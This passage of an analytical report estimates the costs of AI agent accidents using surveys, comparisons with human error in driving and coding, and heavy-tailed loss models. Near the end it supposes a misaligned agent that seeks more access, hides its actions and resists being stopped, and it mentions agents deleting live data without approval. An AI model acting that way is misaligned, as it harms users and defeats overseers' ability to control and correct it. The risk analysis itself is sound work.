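In an anonymous survey, executives may report losses that their companies would never publicise. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Of these, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY estimated the average loss at $4.4 million, which it described as conservative, and the total for the whole sample at $4.3 billion (*How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*).

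Most of these losses may have little to do with agent accidents. EY asked about AI in general and does not report losses from agents separately. The most common problems were breaches of AI regulations (57%), harm to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). If agent accidents made up 5% of the losses, they would average $220,000 per company, and if they made up half, $2.2 million. The published results give no reason to prefer either share. EY also does not report what period the losses cover, so it would be a mistake to treat $4.4 million as a yearly figure.

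The average may also depend on what value EY assigned to the highest range of losses. EY compares companies that lost $1 million or less with companies that lost more than $10 million, which suggests that executives chose from ranges. If, for example, 15% of companies were in the top range, valuing their losses at $30 million each instead of $10 million would add $3 million to the average for the whole sample.

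When 99% of companies report losses, the question is probably too broad to separate companies with serious problems from the rest. National results are similar. EY reports that nearly 98% of UK respondents had losses, averaging $3.9 million. In Singapore, 100% did, but EY surveyed only 30 people there. Even if one company in 20 had no losses, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about a fifth of the time.

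The executives may also not have known their companies' losses well. When EY asked them to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. EY also sells services for managing AI risk, so it benefits from high figures.

The survey does support the modest conclusion that executives at large companies believe AI problems have already cost them money, on average less than half a percent of one year's revenue. It can't be used to calculate the average cost of an accident because it doesn't include the number of accidents that caused the losses.

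### An illustrative year

No public source has all the inputs for a worldwide total, so the estimate below uses assumed figures and only illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose agents carry out 100 billion tasks a year that could cause a loss if they went wrong. That is about 270 million a day, or three a day for each of 90 million users. Suppose also that between one in a million and one in 10,000 of these tasks ends in an accident, and that the average accident costs between $100 and $10,000.

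| Accident rate | Accidents a year | Total at $100 each | Total at $1,000 each | Total at $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The total ranges from $10 million to $100 billion, with a middle case of $1 billion. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest because the accident rate and the average cost each vary by a factor of 100. The example holds the number of tasks fixed. If that number could also be ten times higher or lower, the total would range from $1 million to $1 trillion.

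The assumed accident rates roughly match the little evidence available. Tang and colleagues' logs contained about five hard-to-reverse episodes per 10,000 coding sessions. That is above the top of the range, but their figures imply about six user messages per session in code editors and 13 on the command line. If each message counts as one task, the rate is 5 or 6 per 100,000 tasks, in the upper half of the range. Other kinds of work may be safer or more dangerous than coding.

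That comparison leaves out damage that users could easily reverse, which was more than 100 times as common and, on the same count, occurred in at least five of every 1,000 messages. If that rate held for all 100 billion tasks and each repair took $10 worth of someone's time, the yearly cost would be $5 billion, five times the middle case. An analyst therefore has to decide at the start whether ten-minute repairs count as accidents. Including them raises the accident rate but lowers the average cost per accident. Because the two inputs tend to move in opposite directions, the extreme corners of the table (the lowest rate with the lowest cost, and the highest with the highest) are less likely than they appear.

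The middle case also differs from the expected loss, because high outcomes raise an average much more than low ones reduce it. A true total ten times the middle case would be $9 billion above it, while a total one-tenth of the middle case would be only $0.9 billion below it.

To see the size of this effect, suppose that the rate and the cost vary independently, and that each has a 90% chance of being within its assumed range. Suppose also that each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve when plotted on a scale where each step multiplies the value by ten. The total then has a 90% chance of being between about $39 million and $26 billion. Its median is $1 billion, but its average is about $7 billion.

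EY's survey does not show which part of the table is realistic. Its 975 companies reported a combined $4.3 billion in losses, more than four times the middle case for the entire world. The middle case may be too low, or most of EY's total may come from other AI problems or from more than one year. None of the totals in the table subtract what people would have lost doing the same tasks.

### What would narrow the range

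The accident rate would be easier to pin down than the cost. At the middle rate, a random sample of a million tasks would contain about ten accidents. Sampling error alone would leave the estimated rate between roughly 5 and 18 per million, a factor of less than four instead of 100. The range for the yearly total would shrink from a factor of 10,000 to just under 400. A sample of that size is feasible, since Anthropic has already classified almost a million agent actions. The hard part would be checking the state of files, accounts and databases after each task.

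The average cost is harder to estimate because it can depend on a few very expensive accidents. Suppose that 999 accidents in 1,000 cost $100 and the other one costs $1 million. The average is then about $1,100. But a random sample of 300 accidents has a 74% chance of including none of the million-dollar ones. The estimate would then be $100, about one-eleventh of the true average. A better design would record every accident above a certain cost and take a random sample of the rest.

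Each record would need more than a single dollar figure. Trout and colleagues propose that incident databases include estimated losses, the type of harm and the parties affected. For a yearly total, the most useful additions would be hours of repair work, the length of the outage, the number of customers affected and any refunds. Trout and colleagues also suggest trying to make a system fail to find out how much damage it could do. That helps estimate the upper limit on cost, but not how often accidents of that size happen.

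Each year's records should also stay open for a year or more, with each loss counted in the year the accident happened. The $2,400 cloud bill went unnoticed for six months, and a lawsuit can take much longer to settle. A total calculated at the end of December would leave out many losses discovered later.

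## Subtracting the accidents people would have caused

The yearly totals in the previous section count every agent accident as additional harm. They overstate the harm of using agents when people would have made harmful mistakes on the same work, such as deleting the wrong files or misreading invoices.

Net accident cost is the loss from agent accidents minus the loss people would have caused doing the same work. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the formula has two parts:

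net accident cost = (agent losses on work taken over from people − losses people would have caused on that work) + agent losses on new work

When agents do work that people would not have done, there are no human losses to subtract, so all of the agents' accidents count. As an invented example, suppose a company moves a million tasks from people to agents. People had 2 accidents per 10,000 tasks, costing $500 each, while agents have 1 per 10,000, costing $2,000 each. Because agents are cheap, the company also gives them another million tasks that it would never have paid people to do.

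| | Accidents | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original million tasks | 200 | $500 | $100,000 |
| Agents, original million tasks | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Agents, new million tasks | 100 | $2,000 | $200,000 |

The gross loss is $400,000 and the net accident cost is $300,000. Agents err half as often as people, but each of their accidents costs four times as much, so their accidents on the original tasks cost twice as much in total. Agents would break even on those tasks if their average accident cost $1,000, and on all two million tasks if it cost $500, the same as people's.

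Net accident cost can also be negative, which would mean agents prevent more loss than they cause. The formula leaves out the value of the work, so a positive figure doesn't show that using agents was a mistake.

Separating new work from work that people used to do takes some judgement. A company that processed a million invoices a year both before and after it adopted agents has probably just replaced human work, while a software team whose output triples with the same staff has added a lot of new work. The two kinds may need separate accident rates, because the new jobs may be easier or harder than the old ones.

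### Driverless cars as a model

The hard part is estimating how many accidents people would have caused. The best attempts come from work on driverless cars, which raise the same statistical problem although they are not agents in the sense used here.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared Waymo's liability claims (claims by other people for compensation after a crash) with those of human drivers. Jang (2026) reports the results in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Those rates were 88% and 92% lower than the rates for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that people would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

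The study compared claims per mile in the same places. It also used a tougher baseline, people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Analysts of office work must also choose a baseline, since the alternative to an agent may be an employee with good software and a careful checklist.

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The percentages also measure only how often claims occur, so a full estimate of net accident cost would need the average cost of a claim.

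Later comparisons cover far more miles but count crashes instead of claims. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. By its figures, its cars had about 3 such crashes where people would have had about 58. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) see the evidence as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

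The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, provides an independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's.

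Most of the work went into making the two sets of crashes comparable. Companies had to report even trivial crashes to the federal government, while about half of all human crashes go unreported. IIHS removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 driverless and supervised crashes. If that share also held for Waymo's driverless crashes, comparing the unfiltered count with police reports would have made Waymo's crash rate look about 50% higher than people's instead of 68% lower.

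Comparisons of crash severity can also mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of a sample of driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 66% of human crashes. But about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. An estimate of how well the software drives should correct for this, but an estimate of total harm should not, because empty cars do reduce the number of people injured.

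Fleet operators also tow a self-driving car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of crash severity. Agent data could have a similar bias if a company's logs record every agent error while employees decide whether to report their own.

### Code written by agents and by people

Many alarming figures about AI-written code have no human baseline. For example, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests. Without knowing how often people's code fails on the same assignments, we can't tell from that figure whether AI made security better or worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of security typically lack a matched human sample.

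Better comparisons use pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can reject or merge into the shared code. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether anyone had to fix merged changes within 30 days. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, checked whether anyone reversed merged changes within 90 days, and also searched new code for "security smells", risky patterns such as a password written into the code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) ran CodeQL, a program that scans for likely defects, on AI-written code and on matched human-written code.

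| Outcome | Agents or AI | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that needed a fix | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Merged changes later reversed | 6.1% to 14.5%, depending on the product | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Changes with a security smell | 2.9% | 4.6% | Kraishan |
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 10.0 | 13.6 | *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement* |

In the first row, the odds that a merged change would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people within the same projects (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). However, the agent that made the change also made 70% of the fixes. If a fix takes only a short instruction to an agent, developers may correct small faults that they would have tolerated in a colleague's code.

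Reversal rates vary widely by product. OpenAI's Codex had the lowest rate and Cognition's Devin the highest, while the other three products' rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The rate across all the agents' changes is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but Codex made three-quarters of those changes. Weighting each product equally raises the average to 11.0%, almost the same as the human rate.

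The agent and human changes in Kraishan's dataset are also only loosely matched, because fewer than a third of the agents' changes came from the projects that supplied the human ones. The study identified reversals from the messages attached to later edits of the same file, so some reversals may have undone a different change.

AI-written code did better than human code overall in the scans, but high-risk alerts were about equally common in both, and in C the AI-written code had more alerts in total. Alerts and code smells are also only warning signs, and many never lead to a loss.

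Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, matched 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 human ones from the same projects and periods. Agents introduced bugs at a similar or slightly lower rate. But the method for tracing a bug to its origin is unreliable: in an earlier test, only 39% of the changes it flagged had actually caused the bug. False alarms can make a real difference look proportionally smaller. In a hypothetical case where 4% of agents' changes and 6% of people's caused bugs, and the method wrongly flagged another 7% of each, the measured rates would be 11% and 13%.

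All three pull-request studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub, so their results aren't independent of one another. Most of the code also dates from 2025, and developers have since moved to more capable models.

Another approach is to identify who introduced known security flaws. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) attributes more than 75% of the flaws in its sample to people. That figure is weak evidence about whether people or AI write safer code unless we also know how much of the code people wrote. If AI caused 20% of the flaws but wrote 10% of the code, it would have introduced more than twice as many flaws per line as people did.

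### Why the comparisons may mislead

Developers choose which jobs to give an agent, and this can make agents look safer than they are. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents mostly do repetitive, well-structured work, most often documentation, updates to outside components and testing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents cause problems in 2% of documentation changes and 8% of new features, while people do so in 1% and 6%. Agents are worse at both, but if 80% of their work is documentation and 80% of people's work is new features, the overall rates are 3.2% for agents and 5% for people. Comparing changes from the same project doesn't solve this, because every project has both easy and hard jobs.

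Review also complicates the comparison, because someone has already accepted every merged change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' changes and 82.8% of people's. Some of the rejected changes would have caused damage, but others were harmless. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 36% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent. The results for merged code therefore describe agents and their reviewers together, which is the right measure for a company that will keep the reviewers but not for one that plans to let agents work alone.

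Code changes written by agents also have different reviewers from those written by people. In projects with both, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people alone reviewed 8% of the agents' reviewed changes and 25% of the human ones. AI tools took part in the rest, often with no recorded comment from a person. If AI reviewers miss the same faults that AI authors make, more of those faults will reach the finished code.

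A pull request is also one of the safest ways for an agent to work, because its changes don't take effect until someone accepts them. The agents behind the PocketOS deletion and the $50,000 accounting bill acted on live systems without that check. A person working by hand would have had more time to notice the problem. None of the code studies measures accidents like these, so their results can't show whether agents' worst errors do more harm than people's.

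There is some reason to expect agents' accidents to do more harm than people's. Trout and colleagues argue that agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and that the most severe AI incidents are getting worse as a result. Their examples range from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Those cases involved chatbots more than agents, and a rise in the worst losses doesn't prove a rise in the average. Still, analysts should have evidence before assuming that an agent's accident does the same amount of harm as a person's.

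Errors can also repeat across copies of a model in a way that one employee's bad habits do not, and counting the mistakes separately may miss their connection. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes a related problem in which agents imitate flawed code already in a project, and their new code then becomes a pattern for more flawed code. If a person wrote the original flaw, it is unclear whether to count the later ones as caused by people or by agents.

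The human baseline is disappearing. The same paper cites Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code. The work left to people may be unusually difficult, and some code credited to people will have been written by agents. Records from before agents became common avoid both problems, but they cover older software and tools.

### Office work, outages and cyber losses

No study of office work compares AI with people nearly as well as the driving studies do. Insurers are a natural source of matched data because they also cover employees' mistakes, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers have relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI.

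Human error causes large losses. Resilience, which sells cyber insurance, attributes more than 85% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to attacks that exploited human error, such as tricking an employee into transferring money (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* (2026) cites a report that found a human element in 62% of breaches.

Neither figure works as the human side of the subtraction. These losses involve an attacker, which puts them outside the definition of an accident, and criminals can trick agents too. The figures also have no denominator, because an insurer can count the employees who fell for a fake invoice but not the invoices that employees handled correctly.

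The 85% share is unstable as well. Resilience puts it at 17.7% two years earlier and links the rise to AI making old forms of attack more effective. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026) gives another explanation. Losses that began at a customer's supplier fell from 81.5% of the total to 2.3% over the same two years, because no large supplier suffered a widespread failure in 2026. If the two categories don't overlap, human error's share of the remaining losses fell from about 96% to about 87%. The overall rise therefore doesn't show that employees became more careless or that attackers became more skilful.

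Even the cause of an outage may be disputed. Amazon blames an AWS interruption on user error, while the Financial Times blames it on the agent Kiro. Moving that event from the agent total to the human total changes both numbers in the subtraction.

### Testing whether agents are safer per task

Agents are plausibly already safer than people at some routine coding. They did better on several measures, and Tang and colleagues found that problems per message declined through April 2026, which suggests that newer agents may do better than the ones in these studies. But agents tended to get the easier jobs, and people did better in the comparison of follow-up fixes. For work in which an agent can move money or delete live data without approval, there is no good matched evidence either way.

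A good record in one setting may not carry over to another. Jang notes that each new version of the driving software changes the risk that an insurer covers. In a pricing model covering about 116 million Waymo miles, a city's own crash record received only 12% to 46% of the weight in the estimate for that city, and data from elsewhere made up the rest. A company that replaces its agent's underlying model every few months will have even less history that applies to its current agent.

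Random assignment would remove the problem of task selection. A company could randomly assign incoming jobs to agents or employees, give both the same permissions and the same review, and have auditors check the results without knowing who did the work. A second trial could measure the effect of agents working at their usual speed and with their usual access.

Such a trial would have to be large if accidents are rare. The company would need about 235,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1 and 2 accidents per 10,000 tasks at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference as large as the one in follow-up fixes (3.7% against 2.3%) would take about 2,500 tasks in each group. A trial of the smaller size could compare common defects, but it would probably contain no serious accidents, so the company still wouldn't know how much harm an agent's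 worst mistakes cause.

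## When a few extreme losses make up most of the total

For many kinds of loss, a few extreme events make up most of the total. If agent accidents are like this, an analyst can infer very little about the yearly total from the harm a typical accident does.

Statisticians call the rare, very large values of a distribution its tail. Adult height has a light tail. The tallest of 1,000 people may be 20% taller than average, which hardly affects the group's average. Wealth has a heavy tail. If a billionaire joins 1,000 people who own $100,000 each, the billionaire holds 91% of the group's wealth and raises the average to about $1.1 million.

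### The Pareto distribution

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. For losses above a minimum m, the probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail index α determines how fast large losses become rare. A loss ten times larger is 10^α times rarer, which is 100 times at α = 2 but only about 13 times at α = 1.1. The median loss is m × 2^(1/α), and the mean is:

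mean = αm/(α − 1), when α > 1

When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, because very large losses become rare too slowly for their contributions to add up to a finite number. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so the usual margins of error for an average do not apply. The table illustrates this for a minimum loss of $1,000.

| Tail index α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of total from the costliest 1% | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 million |
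|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,414 | $2,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1.5 | $1,587 | $3,000 | 22% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $1,878 | $11,000 | 66% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.74 | $2,552 | Infinite | No fixed share | 1 in 170 |

When α falls from 2 to 1.1, the median loss rises by a third, while the mean loss rises more than fivefold. Someone who saw only everyday accidents would barely notice the difference.

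To derive the share from the costliest 1%, let p be the fraction of losses in the top group. That group begins at the size x where (m/x)^α = p, so x = m × p^(−1/α). Losses above x follow a Pareto distribution with the same α and a minimum of x, so their average is αx/(α − 1). Their share of the total is therefore:

share = p × [αx/(α − 1)] ÷ [αm/(α − 1)] = p × x/m = p^(1 − 1/α)

At α = 2, the top 1% of losses begins at $10,000 and makes up 10% of the total (0.01^0.5). At α = 1.1, it begins at about $66,000 and makes up 66% of the total (0.01^0.091).

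### Why small samples usually look too safe

Suppose an analyst averages the cost of 100 accidents drawn from the distribution with α = 1.1. Half of such samples contain no loss above about $92,000, yet losses above that amount account for 64% of the true mean. Samples without them average about $4,000 per accident, compared with the true mean of $11,000. A few samples contain an enormous loss and average far more than $11,000, which offsets the low averages across many samples, but the analyst usually has only one sample. For α between 1 and 2, the chance that a large sample's average falls below the true mean is close to 1/α, which is 91% here.

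Halving the typical error in the average loss takes four times as many recorded losses when the tail is light, but about 2,000 times as many when α = 1.1. When the mean is infinite, the average never settles, as Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. At α = 0.74, collecting ten times as many losses would typically more than double the average.

An unusually large total is usually due to one accident. With α = 1.1, the expected total for 100 accidents is $1.1 million. The chance that one of them costs more than $10 million is about 1 in 250. The chance that two of them cost more than $5 million each, which would also bring the total above $10 million, is about 1 in 28,000. These figures are for independent accidents, so they leave out a single fault that hits many users at once.

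### Fitting a tail

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution across their whole range, so analysts fit a curve only to losses above a threshold, u. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few losses remain. As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest keeping the largest 1% to 5% of losses.

The analyst then fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excess y, the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold:

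P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. For a heavy tail, ξ equals 1/α. A theorem in extreme value theory justifies using this curve. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the smaller losses look like.

A quicker method, the Hill estimator, estimates α by dividing the number of losses above the threshold u by the sum of ln(loss/u). For five invented losses above a threshold of $10,000 ($11,000, $13,000, $18,000, $30,000 and $150,000), the logarithms add up to 4.75, so α is 5 ÷ 4.75, or about 1.05. Changing only the largest loss to $50,000 would raise the estimate to 1.37 and lower the implied average cost of a loss above $10,000 from about $202,000 to $37,000.

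The last step is to repeat the fit at other thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stays steady, because a single threshold can give a false result. Suppose losses follow a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean and variance, and about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 7.4 of the median. The Hill estimator would give an α of about 0.63 for the largest half of the losses, 1.06 for the top 10%, 1.5 for the top 1% and 1.8 for the top 0.1%. An analyst who used only the largest half would wrongly conclude that the mean was infinite.

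The number of large losses needed depends on the question. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives the standard error of the Hill estimate of ξ as ξ/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Estimating ξ to within 20% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 100 large losses, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 400. If the true α is 1.1, it takes about 900 large losses to have an 80% chance of showing that α is above 1 and the mean is therefore finite. If those 900 are the largest 5% of losses, the full dataset must contain about 18,000 accidents with known costs.

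Nothing like that exists for agents. Even if all 92 accidents in the Agent Incident Registry had known costs, the top 5% would be about five losses, and the margin of error would be close to 90%. Scarce data was a problem even for Xu and colleagues, who used assumed loss sizes. When they priced each type of customer using data from the others, financial customers were the hardest to price. These customers had the fewest examples (41) and the heaviest tail, and the average error for them was $1,890, compared with $271 for coding customers.

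Estimates can also disagree when the dataset is large. Dacorogna and colleagues analysed 60,985 losses from cybercrime complaints to the Gendarmerie nationale, a French police force. Their algorithm set the threshold at about €10,000 and estimated α at 1.24, while the Hill estimator gave about 1.04 at the same threshold. The average loss above €10,000 would be about €52,000 by the first estimate and €263,000 by the second. Their published interval for the Hill estimate includes both values of α, but their error formula gives an interval that wide only for about 20 losses, and they had thousands. The choice of method therefore probably explains more of the gap than chance does. They prefer the lower figure because its curve fits the largest losses better.

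### Tail estimates from comparable losses

The nearest substitutes for agent data are losses from operational failures, cyber incidents and data breaches. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) started with 132,126 events in a commercial database, but fewer than 3% had both a known loss and the company details needed for the analysis. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. It found more than 150 incidents that hit at least two organisations and ranked them by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims each year. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) examined losses of personal identity data.

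For comparison, *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, a survey by Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), gives an estimate for marine liability claims, and *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) gives one for economic losses from extreme weather and climate events.

| Type of loss | Tail index α | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking | 0.7 to 1.2 | Chen and Wang |
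| Cyber losses, from earlier studies | 0.6 to 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber losses in a commercial database | Mostly below 0.5 | Malavasi and colleagues |
| Cybercrime complaints in France | 1.24 | Dacorogna and colleagues |
| Cyber incidents, by number of victims | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Identity-data losses, by amount of data | 0.7 | *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* |
| Marine liability claims | 0.9 to 1.25 | Albrecher and Beirlant |
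| Climate extremes | 2.5 | *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* |

Most of the estimates for computing and operational losses are near or below 1, well below the estimate for climate extremes. But only two of the eight banking estimates are significantly below 1.

Estimates based on counts of victims or records may overstate how heavy the tail of financial losses is. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If total cost grows with the square root of the number of records, for example, an α of 0.7 for records becomes 1.4 for money, and the mean financial loss is finite.

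Two of Malavasi and colleagues' categories resemble agent accidents because they cover errors more than attacks. The 57 losses from mistakes in configuring or running IT systems had a median of $0.8 million and a mean of $18.8 million. The 39 losses from errors in processing orders and similar transactions had a median of $2.6 million and a mean of $86.4 million. A heavy tail would produce such gaps between median and mean, but the samples are far too small to measure α well.

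### The debate over infinite means

Chen and Wang accept the objection that the world contains a finite amount of money, but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better and that putting a limit on them can give varying or misleading results.

Suppose losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 0.74 and a minimum of $1,000, and any loss above a cap counts as equal to the cap. The mean is about $137,000 with a cap of $1 billion, $460,000 with a cap of $100 billion and $1.5 million with a cap of $10 trillion. All three means are finite, but they depend largely on the analyst's choice of cap, and a record of ordinary losses gives little guidance on where to set it.

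Sometimes a limit is visible in the data. Albrecher and Beirlant describe yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, where the 15 largest values fall below the line a Pareto distribution would predict. The fitted maximum is 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Tails can also thin out gradually, for instance because insurers inspect the largest claims more closely. For an agent, a spending limit would cap unwanted charges but not the harm from deleted data.

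*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) finds that the maximum size of a data breach seems to grow over time, and all its estimates of α are below 1. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fit large hacks equally well. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution for their incidents either. The two distributions may match over the observed range but give very different probabilities for losses 100 times larger.

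A tail can also look heavier than it is when large losses are more likely to be recorded. This is true of the database that Malavasi and colleagues used, which draws on news reports and public filings. If the chance that a loss becomes public grows in proportion to the loss raised to the power 0.3, a true α of 1.3, which implies a finite mean, would appear as 1.0, which implies an infinite one. The French complaints come largely from individuals and small businesses, which may be one reason their tail looks lighter.

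The choice of thresholds is another weak point. For each category, Malavasi and colleagues used the lowest threshold at which a statistical test did not reject the generalized Pareto distribution. For IT configuration errors, this meant keeping all 57 losses, the smallest of which was $1,200. With so few losses, the test could easily miss a poor fit, and low thresholds can exaggerate the tail, as in the lognormal example.

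The dispute may never be settled. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution. For agent accidents, a safer approach would be to report the expected loss up to a stated cap, such as $1 billion per event, and to estimate larger losses separately. The capped estimate would then depend less on assumptions about losses larger than any observed so far.

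### Whether agent losses are becoming heavier-tailed

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail of AI losses is getting heavier. They cite the progression from invented refund policies to lawsuits over deaths, as well as Anthropic's Mythos models, which found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when safeguards were disabled or bypassed. But they conclude only that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling extreme risks.

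This evidence shows that larger losses have become possible, but it doesn't show a change in α. Even if the distribution stays the same, the largest of n losses grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). If the number of losses rose 3.77-fold, as the incident index from Trout and colleagues did in two years, the largest loss would more than triple at α = 1.1 simply because there were more accidents. If agents took on more valuable work and every accident cost twice as much, the total would double without changing α. To show a heavier tail, an analyst would have to find that the largest losses had grown faster than typical ones, and no public dataset has the necessary costs for successive years.

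The examples also mostly fall outside agent accidents, since the lawsuits concern chatbots and the Mythos findings concern misuse.

A better reason to expect heavy tails is that agents work for organisations of very different sizes. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with α close to 1. If the cost of an agent's error were proportional to firm size, accident losses would have the same α. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* supports such a link, since the largest data losses it records increase with organisation size. But an agent's mistake usually damages one system rather than the whole firm. If the cost grew only with the square root of firm size, α would be about 2. Agent accidents could therefore plausibly have a heavy tail with a finite mean, although no direct measurement confirms this.

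### The limit on extrapolating from accidents

With an estimate of α, an analyst can extend the curve to losses that have never occurred. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that agents cause a million accidents a year that each cost at least $1,000. The expected yearly number of accidents above $100 billion is:

1,000,000 × (1,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000)^α

This gives one such accident in 10 billion years at α = 2, one in a million years at α = 1.5 and one in about 630 years at α = 1.1. A modest error in α therefore changes the answer by a factor of thousands or more. At α = 0.74, about one would happen each year, and 36 accidents a year would exceed $1 billion. Since nobody has reported losses on that scale, either agents cause far fewer accidents than assumed here or the losses have a lighter tail.

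Henderson and colleagues made this kind of extrapolation for cyber incidents. The largest incident in their data was the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They estimate that an event 100 times larger, which they value at $200 billion, would occur about once every 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. The 206 years is an average over 10,000 refitted curves, and a few curves with very long waiting times pull it up. Averaging the yearly probabilities instead would give a yearly risk above 1 in 206.

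The model also fits history poorly. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine such events since 1998. Henderson and colleagues point out that 82% of the losses in the historical record fell between 1998 and 2004, so the risk may have changed since then. A tail fitted to agent accidents could also go out of date.

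Even with a perfect estimate of α, extrapolating from small losses to enormous ones is only reliable if the same process produces both. Henderson and colleagues make this assumption about cyber events. It is plausible for many of them, since a flaw in shared software can reach five companies or 5,000 by the same route. It is much less plausible for deleted databases and catastrophic misalignment. An agent that deletes a database by mistake has usually done its damage once the command has run, and people can start repairs. A capable misaligned agent might seek more access, hide what it was doing and resist attempts to stop it, so the harm could keep growing. Similarly, nobody could have estimated the probability of the September 11 attacks from a complete record of accidental office fires before 2001.

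The yearly risk of a catastrophe caused by agents therefore has at least two parts:

yearly probability of catastrophe ≈ probability of a catastrophic accident + probability of catastrophic misalignment

A tail fitted to accident costs can help estimate the harm from routine accidents, but not the probability of catastrophic misalignment. That probability could be zero or 5% a year, and the costs of deleted databases would look the same. The absence of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the probability were constant at 26% a year, there would be a 5% chance of ten years without a catastrophe.

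Small incidents such as broken rules may still be evidence about misalignment, but that evidence comes from how the agent behaved rather than how much harm the incident caused.

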